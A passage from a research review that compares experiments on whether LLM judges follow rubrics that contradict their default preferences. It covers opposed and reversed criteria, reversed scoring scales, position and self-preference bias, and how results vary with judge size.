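Within the Qwen3 family, r rises from 0.19 to 0.76, while the gap between the two accuracies narrows only from 9.6 points to 5.1. Nearly all of the improvement comes from less guessing. At face value, small judges fail because they can't tell which answer the criteria favour, and the default preference decides few verdicts at any size. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest gap, 11.8 points, even though it applies the rule about as often as Qwen3-32B. Accuracy doesn't always rise with size within the Qwen3 family either, since the 14-billion-parameter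 model did slightly worse than the 8-billion one on both sets.

On the unseen criteria, the gaps are wider for nearly every judge.

| Judge | A+ | A− | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.3% | 49.3% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.9% | 60.9% | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 73.5% | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.3% | 78.3% | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.3% | 75.5% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.1% | 81.5% | 9.6 |
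| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 88.2% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.1% | 82.5% | 10.6 |

The gap roughly halves as judges get larger, starting from 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest judge doesn't follow this trend, probably because it guesses on most items, which leaves little room for a gap.

### Incomplete and conflicting criteria

Real users seldom describe their taste completely, so Jia and colleagues also made three noisy versions of the opposed sets. In one, they deleted criteria at random, which left about two per item. In another, they added criteria that had nothing to do with the difference between the answers. In the third, they replaced some criteria with ones that favoured the other answer, but kept a majority on the original side so that the correct verdict stayed the same. These are the accuracies on the unseen topics:

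| Judge | Original | Some deleted | Irrelevant ones added | Some replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.7% | 52.9% | 50.4% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 75.2% | 77.2% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.2% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
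| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 74.8% | 75.1% | 63.8% |

Replacement hurts the strongest judges most. GPT-4.1 loses 17 points and falls behind Qwen3-32B, and Gemini loses almost 20 and falls behind Qwen3-4B. This may be because conflicting criteria leave more room for a default preference. But Jia and colleagues count all criteria equally, and a judge that gives one of them more weight can reach the other answer without disobeying anything. They also made no noisy version of the aligned sets, so the loss from default preferences can't be separated from the loss from criteria that are harder to apply.

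### The user's choice is a poor stand-in for the judge's default

The calculation of d above assumes that the user's choice matches the judge's default. When Jia and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose without any criterion, it picked the user's favourite in only 59.5% of the pairs on unseen topics and 65.1% on unseen criteria. So in about four in ten of the unseen-topic pairs, the "opposed" criteria agree with this judge's default and the "aligned" criteria contradict it.

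The correction for an imperfect proxy divides the gap by 2q − 1. For the topic pairs, q is 0.595, so the gap of 0.076 becomes a default pull (d) of 0.40, about five times the uncorrected figure. For the unseen criteria, a gap of 0.131 becomes 0.43. Because r and d are shares of the same verdicts, their sum can't exceed 1. With r unchanged, they add up to 1.05 on the topics and 1.03 on the criteria, so something in the calculation is slightly off.

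Chance could explain an excess this small. With 980 pairs, a rough 95% interval for the corrected pull on topics runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The excess would also disappear if the default mostly determines the verdict on pairs where one answer has broad appeal, because Qwen3-4B and the user would agree more often on those pairs. Agreement on 61% of them, instead of 59.5%, would be enough to remove the excess.

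In either case, the correction changes the explanation for Qwen3-4B's errors. Before the correction, the judge appeared to guess on 28% of items and follow its default on 8%. After it, the judge appears to guess on almost none and follow its default on roughly a third. Its errors on the "aligned" items, which had looked like guesses, would then mostly be cases where its own preference differed from the user's and it followed that preference instead of the criteria.

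Jia and colleagues give an exact no-criterion score only for Qwen3-4B, so the same correction can't be made for the other judges. Their default pull must lie between the gap and 1 − r. For Qwen3-0.6B, that range is 0.10 to 0.81, which is too wide to be informative. It is 0.05 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B and 0.06 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1. Under these assumptions, Qwen3-4B follows its default more than twice as often as GPT-4.1 does, even at the top of GPT-4.1's range. Their uncorrected gaps on the topic pairs were nearly the same, at 7.6 and 6.4 points.

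### How far the labels can be trusted

Gemini's results cast some doubt on those assumptions. Its r is 0.78, so default pull can be at most 0.22. To produce a gap of 11.8 points, its default would then have to match the user's choice on at least 77% of the pairs. Jia and colleagues also tested seven reward models, and the best matched the user's choice on only 68% of the same pairs. Gemini might predict users' choices better than all seven, but there is a simpler explanation.

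GPT-4o had to find something in favour of both answers. When one answer was better in almost every respect, the criteria for the other would have been weak, and a judge could easily misapply them without having any default preference. Harder criteria would then account for some of every judge's gap. If they account for all of GPT-4.1's gap, subtracting the same number of points from Qwen3-4B's gap lowers its default pull to 0.06 on the unseen topics but leaves it at 0.22 on the unseen criteria. The evidence that default pull shrinks with capability is therefore suggestive, and much weaker than the evidence that rule-following improves.

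The labels are not arbitrary, since a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on similar criteria scored 97.5% on the opposed topic items, although it may partly have learned how GPT-4o interprets criteria. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as GPT-4o and may interpret some criteria the same way, which would raise its score relative to Gemini's.

Answer order is another weakness. Jia and colleagues showed each pair in only one order, reasoning that the labels were fairly balanced. But in the set of unseen criteria, the user's preferred answer was in one position in 440 pairs and in the other in 353. A judge that always picked the more common position would score 55.5% on the aligned items and 44.5% on the opposed ones, an 11-point gap without any preference about content. Position bias could therefore produce all of Qwen3-0.6B's 8-point gap, since that model guesses on most items. It matters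 less for the large judges because they seldom guess.

*Multi-Crit* tests judges on answers about images, and people wrote its labels, so it avoids the dependence on GPT-4o. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, with three students assigned to each pair. The final set has 782 cases in which two criteria favour different answers. The best proprietary models got every criterion of a pair right in 32.8% of open-ended tasks and 53.2% of reasoning tasks, and open models did worse. These scores understate accuracy on individual criteria, since the average pair has more than three criteria and a judge has to get them all right. If a judge's errors were independent, an accuracy of about 72% per criterion would produce the 32.8%.

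*Multi-Crit* provides little evidence about how much judges' own preferences interfere with applying a rubric. It discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about the overall winner, and kept mostly pairs of similar length. That removed many of the cases in which judges share a strong preference, so much of the remaining difficulty probably comes from telling the two responses apart on a given criterion.

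### An earlier test with a harsher criterion

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers to the same prompt, with two criteria that favor opposite answers. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the economics of pizzerias. The economics answer should win under the criterion "Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry", and the other should win under a criterion about nutritional and historical facts. GPT-4 Turbo generated the prompts, answers and criteria, and people agreed with the intended verdict on 97 of 100 sampled items.

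Both criteria apply to every pair, so on each pair one agrees with the judge's default and the other opposes it, whatever that default is. The overall accuracy is therefore the average of A+ and A−, and r is twice that average minus 1. This gives r without a stand-in for the default, but the default pull remains unknown. The judges scored each answer separately, so answer order did not affect the scores.

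Pitis and colleagues then tried a much more unusual criterion on a different set of comparisons, Preference Bench. The criterion began "We are seeking bad examples" and told the judge to rate poor responses higher. A judge that followed it would agree with the usual labels far less than half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy, opposite criteria | r | Agreement with usual labels, no criterion | Agreement when told to prefer bad answers |
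|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 67.9% | 0.36 | 83.1% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 85.0% | 0.70 | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 72.6% | 0.45 | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 0.85 | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 0.80 | 85.4% | 30.9% |

The r column is again calculated from the published accuracies. The two instruction-tuned Llama models differ only moderately on the pineapple kind of criterion, but much more on the criterion that rewards bad answers. There, the 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed its verdicts, while the 70-billion-parameter model reversed about three-quarters of its own. The pattern was the same on comparisons from Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena), where agreement fell from 72.7% to 69.8% for the small model and from 77.8% to 35.2% for the large one.

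The small model failed to follow its instructions even though it could usually tell which answer was better. With no criterion, it picked the better answer 88% of the time, and picking the worse one requires the same comparison. This is a clearer case of a small judge failing to follow a rule than any in the Qwen3 results.

Size did not help without post-training, however. The base 70B model completely ignored the instruction to give bad answers high marks, and it did worse on the ordinary criteria than the instruction-tuned 8B model. The experiment also used only one wording and one family of models, which is now more than two years old. A small judge may have treated the instruction as a mistake in the prompt, and a plainer explanation of why someone wanted bad examples might have changed its behaviour.

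### Benchmarks whose principles mostly agree with the default

Two benchmarks from 2025 appear to measure the same ability on a larger scale. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced RABench in *RewardAnything*. It gives a judge a principle, a prompt and a list of answers to rank. Its 50 principles cover content, structure, tone, logic and style. One, for example, is to favour clear and concise language without jargon. Ten models wrote the answers, each told to follow the principle. Four strong models then ranked the answers, an algorithm found the order that most of them agreed on, and two people checked each result. The 1,002 rankings that remained correspond to 31,806 pairs of answers.

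GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of the pairs correctly, DeepSeek-V3 80.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.8%, Qwen3-8B 71.3% and GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, 64.3%. The three larger judges scored highest, but they were also three of the four models that produced the labels, which gave them an advantage that the two small judges didn't have.

RABench is also a weak test of rubrics that oppose a judge's default preferences. Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of their own judge without any principles, and it still got 67.4% right. If that judge's preferences are typical, the principles oppose the default on only about a third of the pairs. This makes sense because all the answers were attempts to follow the principle, so the more capable writer will often have produced the answer that both followed it more closely and was better overall.

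The problem is more severe in PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The human labels on its 487 pairs are good, because three annotators had to agree that one answer satisfied a principle and the other did not. But the seven principles concern accuracy, clarity, relevance, repetition, missing information, unmet requirements and replying in the right language. Hardly any judge would prefer a repetitive answer or one in the wrong language, so a judge can usually pick the right answer by following its own preferences. A conventional reward model that was not given the principle scored 89.5%, against 91.6% for Wang and colleagues' comparable model that was.

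PrincipleBench results for judges that reason in writing show no trend with size. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 67.2%, an 8-billion one 73.5%, a 32-billion one 73.9% and a 49-billion one 82.1%. All four were trained specifically as judges, each by a different method. Wang and colleagues suspect that such judges put too much weight on correctness because they descend from models trained on mathematics and code. If so, they have learned a preference for correct answers that interferes when the principle is about clarity or repetition. Part of their shortfall against conventional reward models also comes from the scoring method. Judges that compare answers had to be right in both orders, while the reward models scored each answer alone, so order could not affect their results.

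### Listed criteria and the weight of style

A judge's default preferences can also matter when a rubric lists several criteria but doesn't say how to weigh them. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt of the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark so that the judge compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between the compared models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

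These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge may first form an overall impression and then give a style score to match it. Feuer and colleagues therefore altered the answers of one high-scoring model and measured how much its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible without removing any facts lowered it by 63%.

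The compression result is the closest to a failure of rule-following, because the rubric listed conciseness as a merit and the compressed answer kept the facts. But extreme compression can make an answer unpleasant to read, and the rubric gave no weights, so a judge that gives far more weight to style than to conciseness has not violated it. Pan and colleagues' term "silent value completion" describes this better than "disobedience" does. A developer who wants factual errors to lower a score more than sarcasm does has to state that priority, and only then would the same experiment show whether the judge follows it.

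A follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), tested how well a judge's own scores on the five criteria predict its individual overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last two judges reasoned in writing first. Without that reasoning, the unexplained share rose to about 60% for QwQ-32B and to between 87% and 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. In one of the two groups of models that the judges compared, scores on most criteria also correlated with each other at more than 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between those criteria.

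The large unexplained share is compatible with the near-perfect correlation for style in 2024. The correlation was based on averages over hundreds of questions, in which random variation cancels out, while the unexplained share concerns single verdicts. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from sources other than hidden preferences. The prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question at hand, and one formula fitted to all questions can't capture weights that change from question to question. The researchers also counted a verdict as "no preference" when their program couldn't read it, which would have added noise for judges that format their output badly. The experiment shows that these judges did not combine the criteria consistently, but it does not identify what they used instead.

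### Judges that mark their own work

A judge can be biased even when the rubric leaves almost nothing open to interpretation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and others were unit tests for programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A judge saw one output and one criterion and decided whether the output met it. Twelve models both wrote outputs and judged them.

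Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an output objectively failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and general leniency does not raise the ratio.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically clearly so: Gemma 3 27B's at 1.08 and Qwen3 235B's at 1.30. On LiveCodeBench, most of the ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, although it judged 97% of all criteria correctly. Its ratio was so high partly because GPT-5 almost never passed another model's faulty code, which made the denominator tiny.

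This may be a failure to recognise errors rather than a preference. A model that wrote faulty code because it misunderstood the problem may misunderstand it again when it marks the code. It would then pass its own failures more often than other models' without favouring them. That explanation is less plausible for a ban on commas, where the effect is small. Pombal and colleagues also found more self-preference when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked criteria, so explicit criteria seem to reduce the bias even if they do not remove it.

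Larger judges were not consistently less biased. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 2.21 for Qwen3 4B to 1.08 for the 30B model and 0.83 for the 235B model, but on IFEval the 235B model had the highest ratio of the three. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has criteria that require more judgement and that no program can check, so a majority vote of judges from five model families served as the reference. The bias shifted some models' scores on this benchmark by up to 10 points. Criteria that describe a fault, where responses lose points for meeting them, were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria that describe a merit.

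### Newer judges

All the judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, including those in Pombal and colleagues' 2026 paper. No published experiment appears to test models released in 2026 on opposite criteria. Current judges are therefore probably more accurate than the ones Jia and colleagues tested, and nobody seems to have checked whether the difference in accuracy between small and large judges has narrowed.

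The closest recent results conflict on whether larger judges are better at overriding their defaults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) planted superficial cues in answers and found that they swayed larger judges less often than smaller ones, at least among judges that write out their verdicts. This is consistent with defaults having less influence on larger judges, but the instructions did not ask for anything the judges would normally mark down. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbering of a scoring scale and found that the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of five benchmarks.

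## Experiments that reverse the rubric or its scoring scale

Opposite criteria usually name ordinary merits, such as brevity and depth, and a judge may favor both to some extent. A harsher test reverses a single criterion, so that answers that passed before should now fail. Other experiments keep the criterion's meaning but reverse the scoring scale or the question the judge answers. These two kinds of reversal make quite different demands on a judge, even though they look similar.

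### Reversing what the criterion asks for

Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation. In one example, a patient's blood-pressure drug hasn't worked, and the reply must name a standard second-line drug class with a correct starting dose. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decides whether a reply satisfies or violates one criterion.

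The researchers used 1,000 conversations with answers from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote a reversed version of each criterion, and the researchers checked the reversals by hand. The same judge evaluated both models' answers. When it saw the same answer under the reversed criterion, its verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

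Even these low rates overstate the judge's ability to apply reversed criteria. On Gemma's answers, it returned "satisfied" 133 times under one version of the criteria and 51 times under the other. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, about 170 of them would differ, and 168 did. For Llama's answers, the same calculation predicts 327 differences, and there were 322. The judge's verdict on a criterion therefore had almost no connection with its verdict on the reverse. A judge that applied both correctly should have given opposite verdicts nearly every time.

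Most of the unchanged verdicts were rejections. The judge answered "violated" to both the criterion and its reverse for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's. Rejecting both may sometimes have been correct. For example, a reply that only tells the patient to see a doctor fails both "name the right dose" and "name a wrong dose". If the reverse is instead "do not name a dose", the same reply fails the original criterion and passes the reverse. Checking by hand that the meaning has been reversed therefore doesn't guarantee that a reply meets exactly one of the two criteria.

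The wording of the criteria may also have affected the judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the original criteria, without the answers, and it predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy could be legitimate, because some criteria are hard to meet and most answers fail them. But words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated. Reversing a criterion often adds a "not", which might push the judge towards "violated" whatever the answer contains.

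### The same judge with the criterion held fixed

A second experiment makes it hard to attribute the low flip rates to disobedience. Bagaria and colleagues kept the clinicians' criterion unchanged and reversed the answer instead. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it, and these were again checked by hand. The judge then marked each answer separately.

The judge accepted the answer written to satisfy the criterion and rejected the one written to violate it in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Overall, it accepted 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, so about 60% of its individual verdicts were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. The judge was poor at deciding whether a medical answer met a criterion even though the task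 was not designed to oppose its default preference, so many of its failures under reversed criteria probably have the same cause.

Subtracting the reversal experiment's results from the control's doesn't show how often the judge disobeyed the criterion. The reversal experiment had no independent labels for the answers, so it counted every change of verdict as correct. The comparable figure in the control is therefore the rate of all changes in either direction, which was 55.6%, well above the 16.8% and 32.2% in the reversal experiment. Some of that difference could come from the judge ignoring the criterion, but the answers also differed. The control used answers written to pass or fail, while Gemma's and Llama's answers may often have met neither version of the criterion. The judge accepted about half of all answers in the control, so it doesn't reject everything out of habit, but it accepted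 only 9% of Gemma's and 19% of Llama's in the reversal experiment. It may have rejected the rest correctly, or it may have failed to follow the criterion, marking answers down under either version because it judged them poor overall.

Bagaria and colleagues also sampled with some randomness and did not repeat identical prompts, so an unknown number of flips happened by chance. They tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether a larger one would do better.

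### Which differences judges fail to notice

The control used answers from a small model, and some of them may not have violated the criterion. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem by having three people independently label all 478 of their edits. Of the 288 edits meant to make a scientific claim go further beyond its evidence, they kept the 246 that most annotators agreed had done so. They also dropped two kinds of edit that added words and were meant to be harmless, because the annotators could not agree that the meaning had stayed the same.

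The seven judges missed some kinds of overclaiming much more often than others. They noticed 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all of them, but only 26.2% of those that made a claim firmer, for example by removing "may". They noticed stronger quantifiers and extensions to a new domain most often, at 44.5% each, and removed hedges least often, at 21.0%. The human annotators agreed about equally often on wider and firmer claims, so the firmer ones were not harder for people to spot.

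A judge that overlooks four out of five missing hedges will often give the same verdict whether the criterion rewards cautious wording or is reversed to reward confident wording. Its developer could mistake these oversights for a preference that overrides the rubric.

Size is a poor guide to which judges notice more. At settings where every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits, these were the shares of meaningful edits that changed it:

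| Judge | Meaningful edits noticed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.3% |

Llama 4 Scout, which has more than 100 billion parameters, comes last, far behind two judges with 24 and 30 billion. But the judges come from seven developers, so differences in training could easily hide an effect of size.

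### A reversal whose correct verdict is certain

The medical experiment leaves it unclear whether the reversed criterion required the opposite verdict and whether the judge could detect this. Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* largely resolves both doubts. An independent researcher self-published the paper, so its results deserve more caution than the others, but its design is unusually clean.

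The judge compares two very short, true biographies of the same person, which share an occupation but differ in one other fact. In one pair, the first biography gives the woman's field as happiness and the second as management. The rubric assigns points to facts, with more for one field than the other, and the reversed rubric swaps the points. A program can compute the correct winner in each case. Two paraphrases of the original rubric are also included, and these should not change the winner.

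Uyar ran 600 such sets with two judges and averaged their probabilities over both orders of the biographies. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was right under the original rubric in 78.3% of the sets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 72.7%. Of the sets each judge got right under the original rubric, Qwen also got 74.0% right under the reversed rubric, but Llama got only 42.9%. Qwen got all four versions right in about half of the sets, and Llama in about a fifth.

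Llama, the 8-billion-parameter judge, changed its choice with the order of the biographies in 94.4% of cases, against 29.2% for the larger Qwen, so these accuracies don't show that Llama had stronger preferences about content. When Uyar used a stricter prompt that stressed the criterion, Qwen's accuracy on the original rubric improved to 86.3%, but Llama's fell to 57.7%, and Llama chose whichever biography came first 99.4% of the time. A judge that chooses almost entirely by position has hardly any preference about content for a rubric to oppose.

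Qwen's errors were more mixed. Of 50 inspected failures under the ordinary prompt, 34 came from answer order and 15 from failing to apply the criterion. Errors also persisted in sets where order made no difference, so position bias doesn't explain all of them.

A second task in the same paper is closer to a true counter-default rubric. The judge gets a factual question, such as where somebody was born, with two candidate answers and an official answer key. Both judges chose the answer in the key every time. When Uyar changed the key to the other answer, Qwen followed it in 98.5% of cases and Llama in 97.2%. Even an 8-billion-parameter judge will usually follow a false key when applying it only requires matching words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model may not have learned where an obscure person was born, in which case the false key contradicts nothing it learned.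 But the result suggests that Llama's trouble with the biographies came more from comparing two nearly identical texts than from a tendency to reject a changed rule.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B come from different developers, so the gap between them can't be put down to size.

### Turning the scoring scale upside down

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reverses the numbers on the scoring scale and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. On the reversed five-point scale, 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, the opposite of the usual order. The researchers convert each reversed score s back to the ordinary scale as 6 − s, or 11 − s on a ten-point scale. After conversion, a judge that follows the meaning of the labels should give the same score both times.

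Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers therefore ran the ordinary scale twice and measured how often the two scores matched exactly. They call this A_floor. The share of matches between an ordinary score and a converted reversed score is A_flip. Their measure of the damage done by reversal is the difference:

Δ = A_floor − A_flip

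On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, the correction changes which judge looks better. Gemma-4-31B had an A_flip of 0.808 and gpt-5.4 had 0.819, so they seem equally good at coping with the reversed scale. But Gemma repeated its own scores almost perfectly, and gpt-5.4 did not:

Gemma-4-31B: 0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169

gpt-5.4: 0.862 − 0.819 = 0.043

Reversal therefore cost Gemma about four times as much agreement. For gpt-5.4, most of the disagreement was there already.

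The researchers did this with seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficits below can be compared only within a column, because exact agreement depends on the number of possible scores and MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
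| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Nearly all the deficits are above zero, and 30 of the 35 are larger than 0.02, the margin the researchers allow for noise. For 25 of those 30, the 95% interval also lies entirely above zero. The judges had to explain their reasoning before giving a score, so they had a chance to work out which end of the scale was which.

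A low deficit is not enough to show that a judge can apply a reversed scale, so it has to be read alongside other measurements. A judge that picked scores at random would agree with itself equally rarely on both scales and get a deficit of zero. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would also get zero, because reversing a 3 gives 6 − 3 = 3. The deficit can also depend on which scale serves as the baseline. When the researchers repeated the scoring on the reversed scale as well, gpt-4o-mini was slightly less consistent on it than on the ordinary one. Using the average of the two baselines lowered its deficit on a subset of SummEval from 25.2 to 23.4 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

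The size of the effect also depends on what the judge is scoring. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether a summary's claims match the source text) and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on their habits with numbers when they can check against something external. They note that safety doesn't fit this explanation, because its criteria are fairly explicit but its deficit was the second largest of the abilities tested on BiGGen-Bench.

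Averaging an ordinary score with a reversed score converted back to the ordinary scale usually brought judges a little closer to human ratings or benchmark labels than a single ordinary score did. However, averaging two scores helps even without a reversal. Across 20 cases, the mixed pair never clearly beat both a pair of ordinary scores and a pair of reversed scores. For Gemma on RewardBench, the mixed pair was 2.8 points more accurate than two ordinary scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones, so that judge may have worked better with the reversed scale.

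### Why reversed numbers don't test a judge's values

Reversing the scale changes the digit a judge has to write for an excellent summary but not which summaries are excellent, so the judge never has to prefer anything it would normally mark down. A judge with an overwhelming preference for long answers could have a deficit of zero, because it would give the long answer the best label on both scales. Another judge could be willing to apply any criterion and still write 5 out of habit for an answer it considers excellent, because scores where higher is better are presumably far more common in training data than the reverse.

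The results on size therefore concern this habit. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, with JudgeBench as the exception. The differences are between 0.01 and 0.03 in either direction, and on BiGGen-Bench the two judges' 95% intervals overlap. The larger model also does not use more computation per token. It uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token (the "A10B" in its full name, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B), while the 27-billion model uses all of its parameters.

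Differences between developers are much bigger. Gemma-4-31B is about the same size as Qwen3.5-27B, but its deficit on SummEval is six times as large. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4, but gpt-5-mini, the cheaper model, did better on two benchmarks, worse on two and the same on one. The smallest open judge had 27 billion parameters, so the experiment did not include the small judges whose adherence to the rubric is most in doubt.

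### Asking for the worse answer

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, reversed the question instead of the scale. Goal-reversed prompting asks a judge which of two answers is worse and takes the other as the winner. They tested it on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge got it right with the answers shown in both orders.

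All three judges that Song and colleagues tested improved. On the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2% for GPT-4o, from 57.1% to 59.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 60.0% to 66.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's gain amounts to eight pairs. Song and colleagues suggest that finding one clear flaw may be easier than justifying a choice of the better answer, or that the question counteracts a habit of agreeable, positive judgements. They don't claim to have separated these two explanations. Part of the improvement comes from judges changing their verdicts less often when the answers were reordered.

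This is compatible with the finding that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 hardly changed its verdicts when Pitis and colleagues told it to give bad answers high marks. Their instruction required the judge to reward answers it would otherwise mark down. Song and colleagues only ask the judge to identify the bad answer, which it can do using its ordinary preferences, and the better answer still wins.

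The answer labels make it even harder to detect when a judge ignores the reversal. Under the reversed question, the judge expresses "A is worse" with the label "B>A", the same label it would use for "B is better" under the ordinary question. A judge that overlooked the word "worse" and wrote down which answer it preferred could still be marked correct, so it could reach high accuracy without following the reversal at all.

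Song and colleagues conclude that stronger judges benefit more, because GPT-4o and Claude gained more than Gemini, but this was true only for pairs written by GPT-4o. On pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini gained 6.0 points, Claude 1.9 and GPT-4o 0.7. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku with the ordinary question, but left them out of the reversed condition because their accuracy was already low. The experiment therefore can't show whether weaker judges respond differently to the reversal.

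### An older test of how much the rubric contributes

Before researchers began reversing rubrics, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) varied how much of a rubric the judge saw, to find out whether judges agreed with people because they followed the instructions or because they already had similar preferences. The study used eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria, from fluency to logical correctness.

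At the lowest level, the judge received only a request to rate quality from 1 to 5. The next level added the name of the criterion, such as "logicality", and the highest added a definition and a description of each score. The researchers also tested perplexity, which needs no instructions and measures how poorly a model predicts a text word by word. The table gives the correlation of each with the human scores, but has no perplexity figure for GPT-4-Turbo.

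| Judge | "Rate the quality" | Criterion's name | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Giving GPT-4-Turbo the full rubric added almost nothing beyond giving it the criterion's name. Murugadoss and colleagues think the model's understanding of each criterion already matched the annotators'. But it may equally have ignored the rubric's details. Both explanations predict the same scores, because the rubrics defined qualities in the usual way and the correct verdicts followed those definitions. Only a rubric with an unusual definition could have distinguished the two explanations.

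The full rubric helped the small judges most, raising the correlation by 0.058 for Llama 3 8B and 0.052 for Mistral compared with the criterion's name alone. Small judges evidently made some use of the rubric's text, at least when it asked for conventional qualities. Even with the full rubric, though, Mistral's scores agreed with people slightly less than its perplexity did. All of these models are more than two years old, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about current judges.

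### Why these experiments disagree with the opposite-criteria tests about size

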